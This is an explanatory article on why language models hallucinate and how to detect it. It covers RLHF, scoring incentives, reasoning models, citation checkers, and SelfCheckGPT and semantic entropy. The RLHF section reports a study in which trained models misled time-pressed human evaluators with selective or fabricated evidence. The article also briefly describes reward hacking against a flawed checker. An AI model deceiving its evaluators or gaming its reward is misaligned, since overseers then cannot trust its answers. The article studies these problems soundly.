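# Using AI to detect and correct AI hallucinations, and training models to verify their sources

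## What hallucination is and what is proposed against it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their text is fluent whether or not it is true. A statement or reference that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination* if it is false or if the source the model received or cites doesn't support it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that this error has little to do with what a hallucinating person perceives. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

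One proposed remedy is a *checker*, a second model or program that judges what the first one wrote. Another is to train the model further, scoring its answers on how well their claims and sources hold up when checked. The two share many components and are easy to confuse, but a checker produces a judgment of an answer already written, while training changes the model and so affects its later answers.

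### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a false claim, where a *claim* is one checkable statement from a longer answer. DeepSeek-V3 made three false claims about Kalai's birthday. It would have made none if it had replied "I don't know", which researchers call *abstention*. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. A checker that treats the second as the first will report errors that the answer doesn't contain.

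A model can also invent a reference. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for citation checkers, counts a reference as hallucinated if it looks plausible but no authoritative scholarly source matches all its essential details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates two cases that this definition combines, papers that do not exist and real papers cited with the wrong authors, title or year. The second case seems to be common. When *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared unverified citations with an index of real publications, only 6 percent bore no detectable resemblance to anything in it. More than half of the unverified citations were probably real papers that narrowly missed the matching threshold, so some citations counted as hallucinated may be matching errors.

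The last failure is harder to spot because the cited source is real but does not say what the sentence says. The sentence may even be true. A reader who only confirms that the source exists will miss the problem, so two separate tests are needed. An *existence check* establishes whether a cited source is real, and a *support check* establishes whether a real source says what the writer cites it for.

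### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four big accounting and consulting firms, published a report on how companies around the world use "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The report seems to contain all three failures. GPTZero investigators checked its 45 citations for *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, and judged that five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 led to a real source but paraphrased its title or fabricated some other detail. The remaining 12 were too vague or flawed for the investigators to tell what they referred to.

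GPTZero had a commercial reason to find errors, since it sells the citation checker it used here and ends its write-up by inviting readers to try it. It did publish its verdict on every citation, so anyone can repeat the check. It judged five of the 45 citations accurate, but the other 40 were not all invented sources, because the investigators found a likely original for 28 of them.

They then judged whether the 33 identifiable sources supported the passages that cited them. By a tally of their labels, 12 did, seven did in part and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supports its passage, and 11 of the 12 supporting sources have faulty citations, so an existence check alone would have thrown out most of the good evidence and kept some of the bad. One of the unsupported passages says a Japanese railway uses AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the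 best match for its citation is a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

The Financial Times independently contacted the organisations that KPMG had described. Swissinfo reprinted its article as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The bank UBS called the statements about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said "not accurate", and Transport for London said "misleading". A spokesperson for the health service in Greater Manchester said that KPMG's account of AI agents triaging patients "doesn't really align" with the press release behind it, which was about a lung-cancer tool. These replies support the finding that several of KPMG's claims were false, but the count of five comes from GPTZero alone.

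In its reply, reported in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, KPMG said that it takes accuracy seriously, had removed the report, was reviewing how it came to be published, and expects its people to follow its AI guidelines, including human oversight to validate content. The firm did not say in this reply whether a language model wrote the passages. GPTZero infers that one did from the pattern of errors, such as consistently paraphrased titles and companies credited with writing articles about themselves. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

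By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated the report's findings, and GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report in their answers. City AM lists similar cases at firms other than KPMG, all involving errors it attributes to AI. Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund, EY withdrew a study, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge.

### A constructed answer

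In an invented example, a model answers a question about the history of a city's tramways in ten sentences, each making one claim. Seven of the claims are true and three are false. Eight of the sentences have one reference each. Five of those references exist, and three of those five support the sentence they are attached to.

The answer's *factual precision*, the share of its claims that are true, is 7 out of 10. A perfect existence check would flag three of the eight references, and a perfect support check would flag two of the remaining five. That leaves three references that exist and support their sentences. Anywhere from none to all three of those sentences could be true, because a real source can itself be wrong. Neither check covers the two sentences without references, so errors there can be found only by checking the claims themselves.

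### False against what?

So far "false" has meant false about the world, but other standards are in use. Liu and colleagues give a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then ask where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who work on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while those who work on general questions might not, because it is correct. Liu and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to state in advance what they treat as the truth, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

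A hallucination is usually called *intrinsic* if it contradicts a supplied text and *extrinsic* if it contradicts the world outside that text. In an example of intrinsic hallucination from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

The meaning of "extrinsic" hallucination has changed, which makes older results hard to compare with newer ones. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), it meant anything in a summary that a reader could not infer from the document. Such additions could be true, but over 90 percent of those in the study were not. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's output with its training data. By this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it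 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, even if the question is asked after the 2024 Paris games. The paper treats the outdated answer as a separate problem of factuality because the remedies differ. Abstaining prevents a fabrication without adding knowledge, whereas supplying current documents gives the model the knowledge it lacks.

Comparing answers with the training data is a sensible way to diagnose a model. It is less helpful to the person who asked about the Olympics and got a wrong answer, and an outside checker can rarely search that data. External reality is the more useful standard for checking, and Kalai and colleagues include it by counting contradictions of either the training data or external reality as extrinsic. A checker needs only the supplied text and the answer to look for intrinsic errors, but it usually needs *retrieval* (fetching documents from a search engine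 or a collection) to find extrinsic ones.

### The stages of training

Developers train a chat model in stages, and each stage rewards something different. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the statements in that text true or false, so the model learns only to produce fluent language. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if the text had no errors, and they give a rough lower bound on the rate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays.

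The next stage is *fine-tuning on examples*. Developers write or select prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. This turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. But training on answers full of facts that the model did not absorb in pretraining can make it more prone to hallucinate, according to earlier work reviewed in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025).

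After that, developers score what the model writes instead of showing it what to write. This is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each answer produced and scored this way is a *rollout*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those preferences, and its prediction is the reward. RLHF reduces some hallucinations, but the reward measures what people like, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

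The reward in RL can also come from an automatic check rather than a person's judgment. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution; in coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. This works because both fields have an easy and fairly reliable way to tell right from wrong. The method is hard to apply to factual writing mostly because a text such as an account of a city's tramways has no answer key.

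### A checker in use, and a second round of training

The first approach is a checker, which examines a model's answer just before or after it goes to the user. The checker picks out the claims and references, looks up whatever it needs, and assesses each one. The system can then flag the bad sentences, rewrite them or withhold the answer. A very simple checker can request every web address in an answer and report the ones that do not work. Even this is worth doing, since *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found in its tests that models given real search results still fabricated 3 to 13 percent of their web addresses. A perfect checker would catch all three false claims and all five bad references in the tramway answer, but it would not improve the model that wrote them. The model might make the same errors if asked again,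 and the checker would have to run again.

The second proposal changes the model through a *second RL pass*, a further round of RL after the earlier training stages, with a reward computed by checking claims or sources. Chen and colleagues did this with two small versions of Qwen3, an openly available family of models. For each training question, they collected web pages in advance. The model wrote its rollouts, a retrieval program pulled the most relevant passages from those pages, and a larger Qwen3 model compared each whole answer with the passages. An answer earned zero if it contradicted them anywhere and one otherwise. Training then shifted the model toward answers that earned one, while a *KL penalty*, which penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour, kept it from changing too much in other respects.

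Such training does not check answers against sources when the model is later used. The web pages and the larger model are used only while the rewards are computed, and the model keeps only the habits it learned from those rewards, perhaps leaving out details it is unsure of or abstaining more often. Those habits can be useful. Chen and colleagues report a 39.3 percent cut in the hallucination rate of long answers, though about three-fifths of the original rate remained. Training can also instil a habit of searching before answering, in which case the model does look things up in use. But the evidence then comes from the search, and training cannot replace it if the search finds nothing.

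A developer can adopt both proposals and even use the same checker for both, but the checker's mistakes can do more harm in training. When the model is in use, a wrong verdict spoils one answer, and a person may notice. In training, a checker that consistently makes the same mistake rewards the model thousands of times for exploiting it. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises but the model gets no better at what the score was meant to measure.

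## Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback is enough

In early 2023, some of the people behind ChatGPT expected RLHF, the training stage in which human preferences supply the reward, to greatly reduce hallucination and perhaps end it. In HackerNoon's *An interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI*, conducted shortly before the release of GPT-4, the journalist Craig Smith complained that ChatGPT had credited him with awards he never won. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that the problem greatly limits such models' usefulness. He was "quite hopeful" that simply improving the RLHF step would fix it, and saw "quite a high chance" of fixing it completely.

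He reasoned that pretraining already gives a model the knowledge it needs about the world, and that the fault lies in what the model then writes, which is what RLHF adjusts.

This works for facts the model has absorbed. But if a date such as Kalai's birthday appears only once in the training text, or never, the model may not have learned it, and RLHF can then at most teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Sutskever also left room for other methods in his forecast. He expected the "human teacher loop or some other variant" to succeed, and a reward computed by looking claims up could count as a variant.

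### LeCun's two objections

One of the two reasons Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought human feedback would fall short was that human knowledge is too large for a few thousand paid raters to cover. He made this argument to an audience in May 2023, according to Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, and said the job would take millions of volunteers, vetted much as Wikipedia vets its editors.

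If RLHF teaches general habits, human ratings don't have to cover every fact. A model can learn caution about birthdays, for example, without anyone rating an answer about every birthday. Coverage matters more for the accuracy of the reward, because a rater who doesn't know a date can't tell which of two confident answers is right, and a model trained on that rater's choices can't either.

The other objection is to next-word prediction itself, which makes language models *autoregressive*. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumes that every token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer has about a 37 percent chance of being correct. Halving e raises that to 61 percent, but the chance falls back to 37 percent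 for a two-thousand-token answer. LeCun describes this problem in his slides as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

He had already written, in posts after a 2023 debate at New York University, that RLHF may reduce e but the model still writes token by token and errors still accumulate. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces the posts.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that e stays constant and that errors are never corrected. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an essay that admits to hand-waving in its introduction, replies that a model may learn to correct small deviations before they grow. A commenter adds a more concrete counterexample, that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong intermediate answer before it finishes, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another commenter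 accepts this for factual errors but argues that long outputs still drift away from the kind of text the model was trained on.

Abstention is another problem for the formula. "I don't know" is a short answer, and it is honest when the model lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues describe a deliberately limited system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be of little use, but it wouldn't hallucinate. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against long answers that attempt everything than against the claim that a model can learn when to stop.

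### Schulman's case for reinforcement learning

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, addressed that last claim in a Berkeley lecture on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. He begins his argument with fine-tuning on examples.

According to The Decoder's report on the lecture, Schulman compared two training questions. One asks for the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this in pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it knows. The other asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the film never appeared in the pretraining text, the example teaches the model to make up an answer, even though "Solo" is correct. Examples can also teach a model to withhold facts it knows.

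The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, attributes the same problem to the gap between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows. Goldberg (2023), elaborating on Schulman's lecture, considers whether the model might just memorise the unfamiliar answer. That would be harmless, but developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and these examples teach it to invent answers. Adding examples of "I don't know" is of limited help, because a model can learn from them to refuse a type of question, such as questions about people, without learning to refuse the ones it can't answer.

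Reinforcement learning changes this because the model writes its own answer before anything scores it. If the model invents names when it has no information, most of them will be wrong, and over many questions this will lower its reward. The scorer only has to check whether the answer is right, without determining what information the model had. In practice, though, a model that never abstains gives the training no abstentions to reinforce. Goldberg suggests first using examples to teach the model to say "I don't know" in some cases, then using RL to teach it when to do so.

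This is a good argument for RL with a truthful scorer, but a weaker one for RLHF, where the score comes from what people prefer. Goldberg uses "RL" for any training with an external score, and he assumes that made-up answers score poorly. In RLHF, that depends on how closely people examine the answers they compare.

### How RLHF turns preferences into training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, describes the standard recipe. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and ranking nine yields 36.

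The model that learns to predict these choices, called the *reward model*, is a language model altered to output a single number for an answer instead of text. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer should be preferred 73 percent of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88 percent. The size of the lead reflects how reliably people prefer one answer, not how serious the other's mistake is. A subtle error that ruins an answer may lower its score less than an awkward opening sentence would.

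In the last step, RL trains the chat model on new prompts, using the reward model's scores as the reward, along with a KL penalty. People don't read most of the answers at this stage. The reward model scores them in place of the contractors, and in the standard setup it has no access to a search engine.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can therefore fail to check sources at two points. Contractors may judge an answer without opening its references, so their rankings don't reflect whether those references exist. Even if they opened every reference, the reward model would later have to score answers from their text alone. It can learn that some references look suspicious, but it can't look up a new one to check that it exists.

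Suppose two answers are identical except that one adds a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Raters who check nothing prefer that version 70 percent of the time because it looks better researched. A reward model fitted to their preferences scores it about 0.85 points higher. If the raters look up one reference in ten and reject every fake they find, the version with the fake still wins 63 percent of comparisons. They would have to look up nearly 29 percent of references before adding a fake stopped increasing the reward.

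According to The Decoder, Schulman said that RLHF relied on human approval, meaning "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers often lacked the information to verify a statement. He also thought rankings were too crude to teach a model when to express uncertainty, because they don't show how much better one answer is than another. A rater can rank a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a false answer, but when the model should abstain depends on the size of those differences.

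### What human feedback did to earlier models

Fine-tuning on examples, rather than RLHF, accounts for InstructGPT's lower hallucination rate on tasks such as summarising, although the results are often taken as early evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination. On these tasks, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of answers, against 41 percent for GPT-3, the model it started from. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), lists the training stages separately, with slightly different figures. Fine-tuning on examples cut the rate from GPT-3's 41.4 percent to 7.8 percent, and adding RLHF raised it to 17.2 percent.

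That seems to conflict with Schulman's warning about imitation, but his argument was about facts the model has to remember, and in these tasks the facts are in the prompt. The order reversed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The same announcement reports scores of 22.4 percent for GPT-3, 20.6 percent for the version trained on examples and 41.3 percent for the version with RLHF. Raters can probably recognise many popular misconceptions without looking anything up, which may be why their preferences helped there.

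OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds a measurement of *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 after pretraining and about ten times as large, 0.074, after later training that included RLHF. Raza Habib, founder of the AI start-up Humanloop, similarly told Fortune (2024) that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers tune them on human preferences.

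The finding hurts Sutskever's case less than it might seem. It implies that the model had a usable signal of uncertainty before RLHF, which his argument needs, and the GPT-4 report also credits RLHF with large gains on TruthfulQA. A model's probabilities on multiple-choice options also differ from how readily it writes "I don't know". Still, RLHF made the model's confidence less informative, when it was supposed to teach the model when to hedge.

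*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to the worry about convincing answers. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, then compared the judgments with known solutions. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. After RLHF the models were no better at these tasks, but the rate at which people accepted their wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems.

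The trained models defended some wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence from the passage. Nobody had asked them to, but it was one way to win approval from a person short of time. Evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught many of the errors, so the result isn't a reason to reject every use of human feedback. But it weakens the case that collecting more feedback will make approval a reliable sign of truth.

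### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Test scores, like human preference ratings, can encourage a model to make things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after pretraining because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know."

Suppose a model has probability p of guessing correctly. Guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Over a thousand such questions, a model that guessed would score nearly three points and give about 997 false dates, but it would still outscore a model that admitted each time that it didn't know.

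Penalizing errors makes guessing worthwhile only above a certain level of confidence. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)k on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of one point, 75 percent for three points and 90 percent for nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question itself, so that the model can match its caution to the scoring. Rankings can't set this threshold, which is also why they are inadequate for Schulman's purpose. They show that a right answer beats abstention and abstention beats a wrong answer, but not by how much, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

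OpenAI's article accompanying the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earns one point, a penalty of 0.05 points per error puts the newer model ahead. With a penalty of one point, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Probably few, if any, users would want the older model for factual questions.

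Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *TruthRL* that a truthful model must not only be accurate but also recognise when it is unsure and abstain. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that this remedy is impractical, because users would abandon a chatbot that declined even 30 percent of their questions and because estimating confidence properly takes more computation. Goldberg had warned in 2023 that a model might learn to say "I don't know" too often, and that a reward with large penalties for errors is not easy to get right.

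Xing's commercial objection seems right about casual use but weaker for medicine or law, where a false answer can do more harm than a refusal. Thresholds also work only if the model's confidence is reliable. A model that is 90 percent confident but right 60 percent of the time will keep guessing under a rule that requires 75 percent confidence. The calibration loss in GPT-4 would make such a rule harder to follow.

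The public benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise don't directly alter a model. Their argument assumes that developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside. In RL on mathematics problems, the right-or-wrong score does affect the model directly, because it is the reward.

### Reasoning models and the reward for a right answer

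A *reasoning model* writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically train one by RL with an automatic check of its final answer. To test whether this training makes hallucination worse, Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with six reasoning counterparts on three sets of questions. The reasoning models had markedly higher hallucination rates.

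They took 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, had not. They reviewed the errors by hand and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps. They suspect the cause is the reward, which depends only on the final answer. A chain of reasoning can include a false statement and still receive the full reward if the final answer is correct.

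Li and Ng support this with three mathematical arguments about a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. First, when correct answers are rare, nearly every rollout scores zero and teaches the model nothing. With a success rate of 1 percent, learning depends on one rollout in a hundred, and the updates are erratic. Second, training has to keep the model's outputs varied to find those rare successes, and Li and Ng argue that this variety increases the risk of fabrication. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero on every rollout, so training has no better rollout to reinforce.

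These arguments explain why RL might fail to remove false answers better than they explain why it would add them. A model stuck on a wrong answer was presumably wrong before it got stuck. The need for variety is the most direct cause of new errors, but whether it accounts for the measured increase is unknown.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale RL. The other four are *distilled*, meaning that developers fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. This trains a model to imitate one with different knowledge, which Schulman and Goldberg both predicted in 2023 would teach the smaller model to make things up. Their example was the then-common practice of training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. So four of the six comparisons may reflect the effects of imitation more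 than those of RL.

The measurements also mix different abilities. On HaluEval, one of the three question sets, the model has to pick the correct one of two candidate answers rather than write its own, and a wrong pick counts as a hallucination. The hand-read sample also came from HaluEval and included only questions where R1 did worse than V3. It can show how R1 goes wrong on those questions, but not how often its reasoning leads to the right answer when V3 gets it wrong.

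OpenAI's figures from the same period point in a similar direction, but OpenAI explains them differently. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. The card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from April 2025, reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI gives a hallucination rate of 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini, compared with 16 percent for the earlier reasoning model o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59 percent compared with 47. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true ones and more false ones. We would expect this from a model that has learned to attempt more answers, though OpenAI does not identify the cause in the card.

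Li and Ng's remedy keeps RL and adds a score for whether the evidence supports each step of the reasoning. Their reward for the final answer still gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that part of the reward keeps the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

### Human feedback as one reward among several

By then, the dispute of 2023 no longer quite matched how developers trained their models. RL for reasoning uses scores that don't depend on human preferences. Human feedback had also changed. Sutskever said in the 2023 interview that OpenAI's raters worked with AI tools that did most of the work, and Schulman thought help from other models was becoming necessary because labellers were struggling to keep up. Goldberg described a cheaper replacement for the rater, a model that scores how well a new answer's content matches a reference answer written by a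 person.

OpenAI made reducing factual hallucinations a focus of GPT-5's training, according to the model's August 2025 system card. The company worked on making the model browse the web effectively and answer more accurately from memory. To measure the result, OpenAI used a language model with web access to check answers to typical ChatGPT prompts for factual errors. The share of false claims was 65 percent lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26 percent lower for the non-reasoning gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o.

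These are the developer's own figures, from an automatic grader. People who independently judged the same claims agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time, and OpenAI says that when it examined the disagreements more closely, the grader was mostly right. The card doesn't give the reward used in factuality training or separate its effect from that of a better underlying model, so it can't show how much human feedback contributed. But a reasoning model with a much lower rate than o3 is evidence against treating Li and Ng's result as a law about reasoning.

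In September 2025, LeCun was still saying that auto-regressive models "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. A falling error rate doesn't refute him, since he had always accepted that training could make e smaller, nor does it confirm Sutskever's hope of a complete cure. For someone deciding how to train a model, the disagreement over what the reward can detect is more useful. If raters don't open the source, a reward based on their preferences can't detect a false reference that looks real.

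## Detecting errors without consulting a source

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers when asked for Kalai's birthday, so a reader who didn't know the date could still tell that at least two were wrong. Several methods detect hallucinations from similar clues, without looking anything up. They use repeated answers to one question, a model's judgment of a text, or the numbers computed inside the model as it writes.

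### Asking again and comparing

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this kind of comparison into an early method for checking general text. They reason that a model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi will nearly always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many words are about equally likely, so a second attempt will probably produce a different one.

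The method needs only an answer and the prompt that produced it. The same model writes 20 more answers at a higher *temperature*, which makes its choice of words more random. A language model then judges whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0 and "No" as 1, and a sentence's score is the average. If 18 of the 20 new answers fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.9 and is probably false.

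To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found errors in 73 percent of the sentences, so flagging every sentence would have been right 73 percent of the time. Averaged across strict and loose thresholds, 93 percent of the sentences SelfCheckGPT flagged contained errors. Finding completely made-up sentences in partly accurate passages was harder, with an average of 53 percent of flags correct, against 30 percent for random flagging.

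Replacing the 20 new answers with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article barely changed the main result, but it raised the score on the harder task from 53 percent to 65 percent. So on this material, checking against repeated answers was nearly as good as checking against a source for finding errors in general, but clearly worse for finding the most serious ones.

Checking an average passage of eight sentences took 20 extra passages and 160 comparisons. A small model built for comparing sentences scored 92.5 percent, almost as high as a large one. Four extra passages worked nearly as well as 20 for rating whole passages.

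### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) proposed semantic entropy as a measure of how widely a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. It targets only *confabulations*, which the paper defines as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when given identical instructions and asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

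Differences in wording would make a poor measure, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore sorts answers by meaning before it computes anything. The model answers the question ten times. Another language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and if they do, they go into the same group. The *semantic entropy* is then

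SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning group c and the sum runs over all the groups. If the model's token probabilities are available, they can be used to estimate p(c). Otherwise the share of answers in each group is enough, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

Suppose a model, asked ten times when a tramway opened, answers 1901 seven times, 1903 twice and 1910 once. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, and ten identical ones would give 0.

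The score applies to the question as a whole, so it can't establish whether a particular answer is correct. An entropy of 0.80 means that the model gave differing dates for the tramway's opening, but 1901 may still be right. If the training text contained a popular but mistaken guidebook, the model might answer 1903 all ten times. The entropy would then be 0, the same as if the model had given the correct date every time.

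Farquhar and colleagues tested six openly available models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld any passage that contained the answer, because the models made too few errors to study when they had it. GPT-4 marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

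They report the results as *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. Because the wrong answers included consistent errors, which the method isn't designed to find, they treat 0.79 as a lower bound on its score for detecting confabulations. For a user who wants to avoid every kind of error, 0.79 is the actual score rather than a lower bound, at least for these models.

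The grouping caused some of the false alarms. One model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping model put these answers in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

### Longer answers

Generating a whole paragraph several times and comparing the versions doesn't work well, because one version may describe a person's family and the next their career. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and had a model write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average entropy of the answers across its six questions, counting the original claim as an answer.

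On 150 claims, 45 of them false, about 21 little-known people, this procedure worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it takes many model calls. Checking the ten-sentence tramway answer from earlier would require 180 new short answers, plus the calls to write the questions and compare the answers. The procedure's main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

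*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks every claim against the same set of new answers. The model writes 25 complete answers, and a small classifier decides whether each one supports a given claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy over those three groups. A claim that all 25 answers contradict therefore scores 0, as does a detail that none of them mentions, although either result should raise suspicion. SelfCheckGPT's average would be close to 1 in both cases.

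### "Fighting fire with fire"

Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, wrote a commentary that Nature published alongside the semantic entropy study. Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* quotes her as saying that one language model does the task and a third evaluates it, which amounts to "fighting fire with fire". She added that using a language model to evaluate a method based on language models "does seem circular, and might be biased".

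Her concern applies more to the evaluation than to the method. The grouping model only needs to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, which often doesn't depend on whether either is true. A model trained on no text about sotorasib can still detect that two answers name different proteins. But in the evaluation, GPT-4's marks determined which answers counted as wrong, so any bias in them would affect every score. Farquhar and colleagues compared those marks with human judgments and found GPT-4 the best of the automatic graders they tried. They also labelled the 150 biographical claims by hand, which avoids the circularity in that smaller test.

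In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, Verspoor also objected that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space". Andreas Kirsch, a researcher formerly at Oxford, told the magazine that repeated answers add to the models' already high energy use, but he thought avoiding hallucinations was worth the extra energy.

### Errors that repeat

The importance of Verspoor's second objection depends on how many errors are arbitrary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if 15 further answers all mean the same as the original wrong one. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

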